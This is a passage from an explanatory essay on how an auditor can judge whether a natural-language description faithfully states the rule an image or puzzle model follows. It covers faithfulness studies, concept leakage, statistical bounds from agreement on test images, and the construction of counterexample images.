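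All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current models, but rules can be graded separately for any of them.

### Stable abstractions of what?

A later study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), appears to reach a more favourable conclusion. It reports that models form "stable abstractions" that generalise across diverse puzzles. Two of its researchers, Beger and Yi, also worked on the earlier study.

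The team wrote a program that generates puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, produced the correct grid 63.5% of the time. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A single test grid per puzzle would often have hidden this unevenness. But failing some of the ten grids doesn't prove that the model had the wrong rule, because it may have misapplied the right one.

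The evidence for abstractions comes from inside the models. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity at the end of the third demonstration, when it had seen everything it needed to infer the rule. They then compared pairs of puzzles and calculated how often two that share some property lie closer together, in this internal representation, than two that don't. Chance is 50%. At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the grouping by operation was strongest, the results were:

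| Property that the puzzles share | How often they are closer together |
|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolouring or removing | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting what to change | 57.7% |

Visual similarity between grids doesn't fully explain the grouping by operation. When the researchers compared only puzzles with closely matched visual features, the figure fell by less than two points, to 71.6%. A comparison based on visual features alone reached about 60%.

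The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. The abstractions in the later study are mainly operations, whereas Beger and colleagues graded whether a rule expressed the concept the designers intended. A model can recognise that a puzzle is about removing objects and still be wrong about which objects to remove. For example, Gemini's rule for the puzzle about top and bottom objects removed two shapes but chose them by size and colour code instead of position. How to select what to change is also the property with the weakest grouping in the table. This reconciliation is tentative because the studies used different models and Mondorf and colleagues did not grade stated rules. They also note that their evidence is correlational, so the model may not rely on these groupings when it answers.

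In one experiment, they trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations for all 1,600 puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right, and all ten right in about 2% of puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, these figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. This is what one would expect if three demonstrations had left the network with many rules that fit, though more training data also helps a network in other ways.

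### Matching an answer and producing it

Grading a stated rule helps an auditor only if the rule is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated rule matches the one the model follows. A stated rule can give the same answers as the model on many inputs even if the model didn't use it. For example, a birdwatcher might recognise robins by their posture but say, when asked, that she goes by the red breast. Her explanation fits every robin she has seen from the front, but it can't account for how she correctly names one seen from behind.

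An explanation like hers is post-hoc. She reaches the answer first, or in some other way, and the explanation may contribute nothing to it. A model that returns a rule and an answer together may be doing the same. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule before the grid, but reasoning models like these work through a problem at length before writing either, so the model may have already settled on the grid when it writes its rule.

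Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether each model's grid matched its stated rule. With text input, the two matched in 98.1% of the cases examined for o3, 92.4% for Claude and 94.5% for Gemini. The figures for image input were similar. They take this as evidence that the stated rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

Match rates above 90% are weaker evidence that a model used its stated rule than they seem, because many matches don't distinguish between rules. In the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's answer fits both its stated rule and the intended one, so it would have matched the stated rule even if Claude had just picked the middle cell. The informative cases are those where the two rules give different grids and the model produces the one that follows from its stated rule. The published figures don't separate these cases from the others.

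The annotators must also have made allowances for errors in execution. With images, o3 stated an intended rule but gave a wrong grid in about 20% of all puzzles. Applying an intended rule correctly would have given the right grid, yet the annotators judged that only 2.6% of o3's grids failed to match its rules. They excluded malformed grids, but these were a small share. Forgiving a misplaced cell is reasonable when judging what the model was trying to do, but the cell still counts as an error when predicting what the model will output.

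A stricter check is to have the model use its rule for something else. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. Besides solving the test grid, each model had to do the following:

1. write its rule as a Python program
2. judge whether each of five new pairs of grids followed the rule
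3. make a new pair that followed it
4. repair a pair that broke it
5. work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the test grids, but the five models completed all of these tasks without error on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell report that models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written it correctly as a program.

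Part of the fall is expected because failures add up across tasks. A model that succeeded 90% of the time on each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also did each task in a fresh conversation, without access to the program they had written, so a contradiction may mean that the model inferred a different rule the second time, not that it stated one rule and followed another in the same answer. Results do vary between runs. GPT-5.4 passed every task on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Under either explanation, an auditor has reason not to treat a correctly stated rule as a guarantee that later answers will follow it.

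### When the sentence is the classifier's input

In L3, the latent-language system of Andreas and colleagues, the support images can affect the answer only through the sentence, so the sentence was certainly used. Using the true sentences raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, so the choice of sentence also mattered.

Even with the true sentences, 22% of the labels were wrong, so a person may misunderstand what the words in L3 meant to the network, although the words certainly contributed to the answer. A post-hoc explanation carries a different risk, that a person reads the words correctly but is wrong to think they produced the answer.

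The same doubt applies to CLIP and other models that match images with captions. To classify a picture, such a model turns the picture and a description of each class into lists of numbers, then chooses the class whose list is closest to the picture's. As in L3, the text is an input to the classifier.

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, investigated which descriptions work best for seven of these models. They trained a language model to describe classes such as flower species, and rewarded it for descriptions that lay close to the images of the class. For a description d, the reward was

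R(d) = average of τ · cos(image, d) − β · KL

The cosine, cos, measures how closely the vectors for an image and the description point in the same direction, and τ is a fixed scaling factor. KL measures how far the language model has moved from its original way of writing, and subtracting it with weight β keeps the descriptions readable.

The researchers ran this procedure for each model on six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the resulting descriptions gave higher accuracy than 80 generic templates. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions by whether they contained any information about the class, and whether that information was visual. For CLIP on the flowers, 45% contained no information beyond the name. An example of this type is "Click to enlarge photo of", followed by the name of the class. Of the informative descriptions, 64% gave only facts that one can't see in a flower, such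 as where it grows. The accuracy of each group on its own was as follows:

| Descriptions given to CLIP | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|
| Generic templates | 63.3% |
| All the new descriptions | 73.7% |
| Only those without information | 72.2% |
| Only informative ones | 73.8% |
| Only informative ones about appearance | 66.9% |
| Only informative ones about other facts | 73.5% |

CLIP gained almost as much from uninformative sentences, such as "click to enlarge", as from the rest, although a person who had never seen the flowers could sort them better with descriptions of their appearance than with such sentences. Across all the models, uninformative sentences accounted for most or a considerable part of the gain in 26 of the 33 successful combinations. Informative descriptions helped considerably on their own in 19 combinations, and in 15 of these, non-visual descriptions were the main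 or a significant reason.

Every description also contains the flower's name, which accounts for most of CLIP's accuracy. The surrounding words may help because they resemble text that often accompanies photographs on websites, so the result doesn't show that CLIP identifies a flower by whether its photograph can be enlarged. In a small follow-up test, adding "Click to enlarge" to an ordinary template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2%, which fits this explanation, but CLIP's accuracy fell slightly.

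The best descriptions also differed between models. CLIP scored 73.7% on the flowers with descriptions trained for it and 69.8% with those trained for ALIGN, another model of the same kind. ALIGN scored 62.2% with its own descriptions and 61.0% with CLIP's. A sentence therefore doesn't pick out the same images in every model.

These results are limited because the training method can be unstable and ChatGPT's sorting agreed with the researchers' only 86% to 88% of the time. The models are also several years old, although Esfandiarpoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that most larger vision-language models used a similar model to process images.

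### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

Another design, the concept bottleneck model, represents concepts as scores instead of sentences and uses them to calculate its prediction. The first of its two networks takes an image and assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The second network predicts the label, such as a species of bird, from these scores alone. A user can read the scores as the reasons for the label.

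Concept scores may be incomplete reasons for a label because of information leakage, which occurs when a score carries information beyond the concept it stands for. Suppose two equally common species both always have black wings. Knowing that a bird has black wings then doesn't help identify which of the two it is. But if the network that scores concepts gives 0.9 to one species and 0.8 to the other, the network that predicts the label from those scores can tell them apart perfectly. A user sees a high score for "black wings" in both cases and cannot guess that the difference of 0.1 decides the label.

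Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A model leaks information about the label Y through concept i if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true value of the concept and Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it. In the example, the right side is 0 bits and the left side is 1 bit, exactly enough to choose between two equally likely species. A score can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

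*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does not use this example of two species, but it describes a remedy that would work here, which is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second network receives it. Both species would then have the value 1, and the label could no longer depend on the decimals. The first network could still separate them by giving one species a 0 for "black wings", but a user could recognise that as a mistake. L3's sentences have no decimals either, so they offer less room for this kind of leakage.

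Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as real lists usually are. If the list for classifying animals omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts.

Such corrections, called interventions, directly test whether the model uses the stated concepts. The tester replaces a score with the true value and checks whether the label improves. If the labels never change, the model does not use the concepts to choose them. If they change as an expert would expect, the model does use the concepts, but it may use other information too. In the example, setting "black wings" to 0 could correctly rule out both species, even though the model still uses the leaked decimals to choose between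 them. The tester can also edit the image instead of the score and check whether the answer follows the stated concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to the objection that leakage prevents users from reconstructing a model's reasoning. He says any model with an incomplete list of concepts has this limitation, whether or not it leaks. That reply seems inadequate when the aim is to predict the model's labels. If the second network receives only rounded scores, any two images with the same scores must get the same label. The label may be wrong, but an auditor who has seen it once can predict it for every other image with those scores. With leakage, two images can have the same readable concepts but different labels.

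## What agreement on a test set lets an auditor conclude

Most auditors can't look inside a model or correct its concept scores. They have a test result and a sentence that states the model's concept, and they may reason as follows:

1. The model labels the test images correctly.
2. The description also gives the correct labels for the test images.
3. Therefore the model follows the description.
4. Therefore the model will label new images as the description does.

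The step from 3 to 4 is valid if "follows" means that the model's rule and the description pick out the same images among all those the model could receive. But 1 and 2 establish only that the model and the description agree on the test images, which would also be true if the model followed any other rule that gives the same answers on those images.

On a weaker reading, 3 means only that the model used the description to label the test images. Even if an auditor could confirm this, 4 wouldn't follow, because the model might rely on something else for images unlike those in the test.

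### Comparing the model with its description

In practice, 1 and 2 are often only roughly true. Suppose the model and the description are each right about 90 of 100 images, with yes-or-no labels. If both are wrong about the same ten images, they agree on all 100. If they are wrong about different images, they disagree on 20. In general, when the model has error rate a, the description has error rate b, and both are wrong on a share o of the images,

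disagreement = a + b − 2o

Two sets of predictions that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the test images. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18%. The range narrows as both become more accurate, and at 99% each they can disagree on at most 2%.

When the description is perfect, the disagreement rate equals the model's error rate. For example, L3 mislabelled 22% of the pictures when it received the true captions.

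To measure how well a description predicts a model's answers, an auditor should therefore compare the two directly. For each image, a person judges whether the description applies, without seeing the model's answer, and the auditor counts how often the judgement and the answer differ. This needs no correct labels, so it works on unlabelled photographs from the place where the model will be used. The judge shouldn't be the model itself. If it interprets "red" oddly, it may do so both when classifying an image and when judging the description, and the comparison would miss the odd interpretation.

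Comparing the model directly with the description can help show that the model is right, but it isn't enough on its own. If the description is wrong about at most 2% of images and the model disagrees with it on at most 3%, the model is wrong about at most 5%.

### What a run of matches supports

Suppose the model and the description disagree on a share d of the images from some source. The probability that n independent images from that source show no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, the same expression as for a rival rule that passes a test. To find the largest d that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5%:

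(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. It is 14% for 20 images, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

L3 had one test image per concept. If a model and its description agree on that image, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Agreement on both test images for a puzzle in *Bongard-OpenWorld* would lower the bound to 78%.

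With enough images, the auditor can replace the original argument with a sound one:

1. The auditor drew n images independently from a source.
2. The model's answer matched the description on all of them.
3. If the two disagreed on more than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the source, such a result would have had a probability below 5%.
4. So, with 95% confidence, the model departs from the description on at most that share of the source.

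This argument makes no claim about which rule the model follows, and it allows for some disagreement.

The 95% figure describes how reliable the method is over many audits. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same bound for a machine-text detector's false alarms, warns that it isn't the probability that the rate is low. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 descriptions on 100 images each, and 900 of them disagree with their models on 3% of images while the other 100 never do. About 43 of the 900 will show no disagreement by chance, so about 143 descriptions will pass. About 30% of those that pass have a true disagreement rate of 3%, just above the bound of 2.95%.

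The same paper warns against letting the results decide when to stop. An auditor who starts again after every disagreement and reports only the final run of 100 matches can eventually get such a run even for a poor description. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the probability of kinds of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed, using a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

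The result is also weaker when the images are not independent. If 300 images are frames from 20 videos, the bound may be closer to 14% than to 1%.

The Clopper–Pearson method, which *Lumos* (2025) describes for certifying systems built on language models, lets an auditor bound the disagreement rate for any number of observed disagreements. With one disagreement in 100 images, the 95% upper bound is 4.7%, compared with 3% for none.

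Clean results are weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean safety test should shift the odds between two failure rates. It takes 138 clean trials to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by two to one, and 458 to favour it by ten to one. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, even 520 clean trials shift the odds by only 1.3 to 1. The same limits apply when an auditor compares a model with its description.

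### When the images also chose the description

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matches appeared by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story as a warning to people who explain neural networks.

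An auditor makes the same mistake by trying ten descriptions on a set of images, keeping one that matches the model every time, and reporting a bound of 3/n. A description that disagrees with the model on a share d of the source has a probability of (1 − d)ⁿ of passing. The probability that at least one of ten such descriptions passes is at most ten times as large. Setting 10(1 − d)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

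d = 1 − (0.05/10)^(1/n), or about 5.3/n

For M candidates, the numerator is the natural logarithm of 20M, so it grows slowly as M increases. The table includes a column for 2,643 candidates, the number of distinct captions in L3's dataset.

| Images, all matching | Description fixed beforehand | Best of 10 | Best of 2,643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 23% | 42% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

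The candidates must be fixed before anyone sees the images. If a model writes its description after looking at them, M has to count every description it might have written, and that number is hard to determine for a modern language model. Using fresh images for the final check is simpler and needs no correction. For ten candidates, this gives a smaller bound whenever more than about 57% of the images remain for that check, because 3 is 57% of 5.3. Support images that helped select the description don't count towards n.

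Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same correction to descriptions of single neurons. The usual method compares a neuron's activity with a list of concepts on a set of images and picks the best match. Yan and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every concept on a list of M differs from its true accuracy by no more than

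√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

This bound allows for mismatches on the test set, so it is wider than the bound for a description that matches every test image. With 300 images, ten concepts and δ = 0.05, the margin is ten percentage points. A description that matched 97% of the test images might therefore match only 87% of images from the source.

When a concept is rare, a description can also be useless despite high overall agreement. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated cases, a concept is present in 0.1% of images and the neuron is active on 5% of them. The two agree on 95% of images because in most images the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. But only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept. An auditor should therefore also report a separate bound for the images to which the description applies. If it applies to only 15 of 300 matching images, the bound for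 such images is 18%, while the bound for all images is 1%.

### When new images come from elsewhere

Kaur sets three conditions for carrying a test result over to actual use: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and success must extend beyond the particular items tested. Without the last two, the error rate in use can be far higher than 3/n.

If the two sources overlap, the auditor can sometimes correct for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability of image x in the test source and Q(x) its probability in the new one. Suppose that no image is more than w times as probable in the new source, so Q(x) ≤ w·P(x) for every x. Adding up over all the images on which the model and the description disagree gives

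new disagreement rate = Σ Q(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x) = w · d

The auditor therefore multiplies the bound by w.

In the earlier example, 3% of the photographs in a web collection show animals that aren't running, compared with 80% of those from a farm camera. If the two sources differ only in how common these pictures are, w is 80/3, or about 27. Finding no disagreements in 100 web photographs then gives an upper bound of 79% on the disagreement rate for farm photographs, and finding none in 300 gives 26%. To lower that bound to 1%, the auditor would need about 8,000 web photographs without a disagreement, or 299 from the farm camera.

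Even a w of 27 may be too low, because most of the animals standing or lying still in the web collection may be dogs. If standing cows make up only 0.3% of that collection and 80% of the farm pictures, w is at least 267. The ratio has to hold for every kind of image that the model might treat differently, and the auditor may not know which kinds those are.

If the test source never contains a certain kind of image, P(x) is zero for those images and no finite w exists. A million matches on CLEVR scenes, where all metal is shiny, therefore give no bound for images of rusty iron.

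Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that, under certain conditions, a network's structure can rule out surprises on unfamiliar images. Their result covers networks built from analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. If such a network has q adjustable parameters, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs distinguish it from every network of the same design that computes a different function.

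This result is little help to an auditor, who has yes-or-no labels instead of the exact numerical outputs it requires, and who is comparing a network with a sentence instead of with another network of the same design. Testing a model with a billion parameters would also take two billion inputs. Many networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a corner. For these networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of inputs is enough. For any inputs the tester picks, two different networks with only three hidden neurons each can agree on all of them, because a narrow bump in a network's output can fit between the tested points.

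They do show that if two ReLU networks of the same design agree on all of a large enough set of random inputs, the networks are nearly equivalent. But "nearly equivalent" is measured over the distribution the inputs came from, so the theorem has the same limit as the auditor's bound.

### Trusting a label without knowing the rule

An auditor can sometimes predict the label a model will give a new image without a statistical bound. The auditor lists the rules the model might follow, removes those that conflict with its answers so far, and checks whether the rest agree on the new image. This applies Ogata and colleagues' test for sufficiency to predicting a model. If the remaining rules agree and the model follows one of them, it must give the label they agree on.

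The surviving rules here are those that match the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. The auditor can conclude that the label is also correct only if the intended concept is one of these rules.

Suppose a model has answered every CLEVR question about metal objects correctly, and the auditor considers four rules:

| New object | Metal | Shiny | Metal and shiny | Metal or shiny | Auditor's prediction |
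|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| polished steel ball | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| unvarnished wooden block | no | no | no | no | no |
| glazed pot | no | yes | no | yes | none |
| rusty iron block | yes | no | no | yes | none |

CLEVR contains no wooden blocks, so the statistical bound doesn't cover the second row. The auditor can still predict "no", but only by assuming that the model follows one of the four rules. If a further test shows that the model accepts the wooden block, it follows none of the four, and the auditor has to find new candidates.

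For the pot and the rusty iron, the auditor should withhold judgement. Researchers in selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer, have studied this policy for decades. According to earlier work that *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes, a learner that must never be wrong declines least often if it answers whenever all the surviving rules agree and declines otherwise.

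The policy can be very cautious. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) cites a 2010 theorem in which the learner always declines to answer. The same would happen with Ogata and colleagues' animals if every way of sorting them counted as a rule.

The policy can cover many images when the set of candidate rules is more limited. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) tests it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, which serve as its coordinates in space. The candidate rules are classifiers that fit a few labelled photographs and whose margin, the lead of one class over the next, changes only gradually with distance. If the margin is 1 at a labelled photograph and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, every candidate must give that photograph's label to anything within half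 a unit of it.

Khosravani chose 50 of 10,000 photographs to label so that their surroundings covered as much of the collection as possible, and the candidates then agreed on up to 80% of the collection. When he chose the 50 at random, they agreed on 51%. The network had already learned from the dataset's separate training images, so it wasn't learning from 50 examples alone. Khosravani stresses that the method certifies agreement among the candidates, and that agreement implies correctness only under further assumptions.

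An auditor can also report all the descriptions that fit the test set instead of picking one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this whenever the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Yan and colleagues do this statistically for neurons. They repeat the matching on resampled sets of images and return a set of concepts that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. An auditor who reports "metal or shiny, we can't tell which" gives a less satisfying answer than "metal", but warns readers about cases like the glazed pot.

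### Objections

Someone who cares only about behaviour has no need to choose between descriptions that agree on every image the model will receive. Research on neural circuits offers an example. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs, then searched for every circuit, or part of the network, that gives the right answers by itself. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps. There are only four possible pairs of inputs (apart from a little added noise), so any of these explanations predicts the network's answers. Méloux and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to ask no more of an explanation than that.

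But nobody can check every photograph the way one can check four pairs of inputs, and the choice between "metal" and "shiny" affects what an auditor should expect in a kitchen. It also matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that models which fit the same records equally well can support different interventions. If a sorting machine misses rusty cans, an engineer who believes it detects metal may look for a fault in the camera, while one who believes it detects shininess will collect pictures of rusty cans. The choice matters more when a company submits an explanation to a regulator. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis of neural circuits and concluded that the resulting evidence is not robust to changes an analyst could reasonably defend.

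Another objection is that all induction has this problem. It does, but that doesn't make all evidence equally weak. Goodman's riddle applies to emeralds as much as to images, and we still make predictions about emeralds. Even the bound of 3/n assumes that future images will come from the same source as past ones. Adding images reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but no number of CLEVR scenes reduces the uncertainty about rusty iron. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* makes the same distinction when it says that more observations of the same kind can't decide between two explanations that both imply them. Kaur compares the situation with medicine, where early drug approvals treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators kept trials but began to ask how large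 a claim each one could support. An auditor who is unsure about rusty iron can also test the model on a picture of it.

The objection that the rival rules are far-fetched applies better to some than to others. A model that switches from red to blue at the sixth object is hard to take seriously, but "shiny" and "contains a branch" are not far-fetched rules. Some rules found in models' outputs would also have seemed far-fetched in advance, such as Claude's rule of returning the second smallest colour code to find the middle colour.

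Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always settle which one to accept either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because its circuit has one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two equally simple explanations that mirror each other.

Rivals that are each improbable can also have a large combined probability. Suppose an auditor gives a description a probability of 50% and divides the rest among 500 rivals, at 0.1% each. If each rival differs from the description on 1% of new images, the model has a 0.5% chance of departing from the description on a randomly chosen new image. On an image where 400 of the rivals differ from the description, the chance is 40%. The auditor can therefore ignore the rivals on most images, but not on that one. These probabilities come from the auditor's prior, and a report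 that relies on them should state them as an assumption.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The bounds in this table are at 95% confidence and assume independent images and a judge who applies the description correctly.

| Evidence held | Conclusion licensed |
|---|---|
| The model and the description are each right about 90% of a source, with yes-or-no labels | They disagree on between 0% and 20% of it |
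| Both are right about every test image, but nobody knows how the images were chosen | They agree on those images |
| They agree on n images from a source, and the description was fixed beforehand | They disagree on at most about 3/n of that source |
| The same, but the auditor picked the description from 10 candidates using those images | At most about 5.3/n |
| The same as either of the last two, but no new image is more than w times as frequent as in the test source | At most w times the bound |
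| They agree on n images, but the new image is of a kind absent from the source | No bound |
| All surviving rules give the new image the same label, and the model follows one of them | The model will give that label |
| The surviving rules disagree about the new image | None, so the auditor withholds judgement |

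## How to construct an image that could refute a description

When the surviving rules disagree about a new kind of image, an auditor can make such an image and see whether the model accepts it. For example, a rusty iron block is metal but not shiny, so a model that follows "metal" will accept a picture of it and a model that follows "shiny" will reject it.

### Two ways to be wrong

For any image, the description either applies or doesn't, and the model answers yes or no.

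| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Description applies | match | description too broad |
| Description doesn't apply | description too narrow | match |

An image is a counterexample if the description fits it but the model rejects it, or if the model accepts it but the description doesn't fit. Such an image refutes the claim that the description states the rule the model follows. A description can be both too broad and too narrow. If the description is "metal" and the model follows "shiny", the description is too broad because it includes a rusty metal block, and too narrow because it excludes a glazed pot.

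In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) apply the same table to many kinds of hypotheses, such as a theory about which stars have planets. They call a counterexample "conclusive" and a match "ambiguous", because wrong hypotheses also produce matches. With images, a counterexample is conclusive only if the picture shows what the auditor thinks it shows and the model's answer wasn't a one-off error.

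### Why images that fit are not enough

The obvious check of the description "red circle", showing the model red circles, can miss errors in the description. Wason (1960) studied this kind of testing in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted, and announced a rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right at their first announcement.

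One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, and finally 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. Her rule was too narrow. The correct rule allowed any increasing numbers, so every set that fitted hers would also have got a yes. Trying 6, 4, 2 wouldn't have helped, since both rules exclude it. She needed a set that broke her rule and still got a yes, such as 1, 4, 9. The six successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for those whose first rule was wrong, and far more of their sets broke rules they had been considering.

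Wason also gives a visual example, from an earlier experiment with 81 cards. If the concept is "red figures" and someone guesses "red circles", all nine cards with red circles will confirm the guess. Only the 18 cards with red crosses or red squares can refute it, because the remaining 54 fit neither the concept nor the guess.

### When images that fit are the better choice

Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than the ones people think of first. Klayman and Ha show that the best kind of test depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. For a description and a model, the possibilities are:

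| The description, compared with the model's rule | Can an image that fits it refute it? | Can an image that doesn't fit it refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| too narrow only | no | yes |
| too broad only | yes | no |
| too broad and too narrow | yes | yes |
| no images in common | yes, any of them | yes |
| same extension | no | no |

An auditor doesn't know in advance which row applies. Klayman and Ha argue that images that fit the description are often more likely to refute it than images that don't, provided that the concept is rare and the description covers roughly as many cases as it should. Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 images the description applies to 200, the model accepts 200, and 150 images are in both groups. The description is too broad because it includes 50 images the model rejects, and too narrow because it leaves out 50 the model accepts. A random image that fits the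 description has a 25% chance of refuting it, while one that doesn't fit has about a 0.5% chance, because only 50 of those 9,800 images are counterexamples.

The auditor can find those 50 more easily by running the model on the whole collection and looking only at the 200 images it accepts, a quarter of which don't fit the description. Klayman and Ha recommend this kind of test too, comparing it to how a meteorologist might study the weather wherever someone has sighted a tornado.

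The choice also depends on which error matters more. Suppose a company describes its image filter as blocking pictures of knives. An auditor who worries that knives will get through should test pictures of knives, while one who worries about harmless pictures being blocked should start from the pictures the filter blocks.

Klayman and Ha also report that people found a variation on Wason's task much easier. Instead of learning whether a set of numbers fit the rule, they learned whether it was a "DAX" or a "MED". They treated these as two rules to discover and tested examples of each, so they tried the sets they needed without setting out to refute anything. An auditor could do the same by asking a model for two descriptions, one of the images it accepts and one of the images it rejects.

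### The procedure

These considerations lead to the following procedure:

1. List plausible rivals. Delete or replace each word of the description in turn, and add features that all the support images share.
2. Find a combination of attributes on which the description and a rival give different answers.
3. Render an image with that combination.
4. Have a person, or a program other than the model, check that the image shows what the auditor asked for.
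5. Put the image to the model.
6. Eliminate every rule that gives the other answer, including the description if it is one of them.
7. Revise the description if necessary, add any rivals the answer suggests, and repeat.

The first step helps but is not essential. Wason points out that one can try to refute a rule without an alternative in mind, by making an example that resembles earlier positive ones but breaks the rule. For images, that means taking a picture the model accepts and changing it just enough that the description no longer applies.

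### The magenta pentagon

Andreas and colleagues' system, L3, described one concept as "a magenta triangle is to the left of a pentagon". The designers' caption also required the pentagon to be magenta, so it is a natural rival. Because the description is broader, any image that separates them must fit the description but not the caption. The auditor could ask for a magenta triangle on the left, a green pentagon on the right, and a white circle and a yellow cross elsewhere, then use the drawing program's record of the scene to confirm that it contains only these objects.

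If the model answers no, the description is too broad and the rival description could still be correct. If it answers yes, the rival is wrong and the original description could still be correct.

Each answer needs a control. If the model answers no, the auditor should show the same scene with a magenta pentagon, which both rules accept. If the model rejects that too, its first answer is not evidence that its answers depend on the pentagon's colour. If the model answers yes, the auditor should swap the triangle and the pentagon, so that both rules reject the scene. A model that still answers yes may be ignoring the order of the shapes or accepting everything.

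The auditor can separately check, without using the model, whether the description states the designers' concept. The description applies to the scene with the green pentagon and the designers' caption doesn't, so the description is wrong about the concept. If the model said yes to this scene, the label would be wrong but would agree with its description. A no would be correct and would show that the description is unfaithful. The paper's only test picture was a positive example that fits both the description and the caption, so L3's correct answer to it doesn't show how the model would label the green pentagon scene.

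### When no image can separate two descriptions

Another of L3's descriptions was "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", where the caption was "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross". An auditor could not find an image that fits one sentence but not the other. If x₁ is the horizontal position of the ellipse and x₂ that of the cross, the caption requires x₁ < x₂ and the description requires x₂ > x₁, which is the same condition.

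Three of Wason's students had a similar difficulty. One announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After learning this was wrong, she tried three more sets and announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. Under both rules, the first and third numbers add up to twice the second, so no set of numbers could have told them apart. Wason observes that such students thought they had changed the rule when they had only changed its description.

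Failing to find a separating image doesn't prove that none exists. To prove that, the auditor needs an argument like the one about x₁ and x₂, or a complete check of every relevant combination of attributes. Either one must also cover the images the model will be used on. No CLEVR scene separates "metal" from "shiny", but a photograph can, so the auditor should try images from another source.

### Choosing the next image

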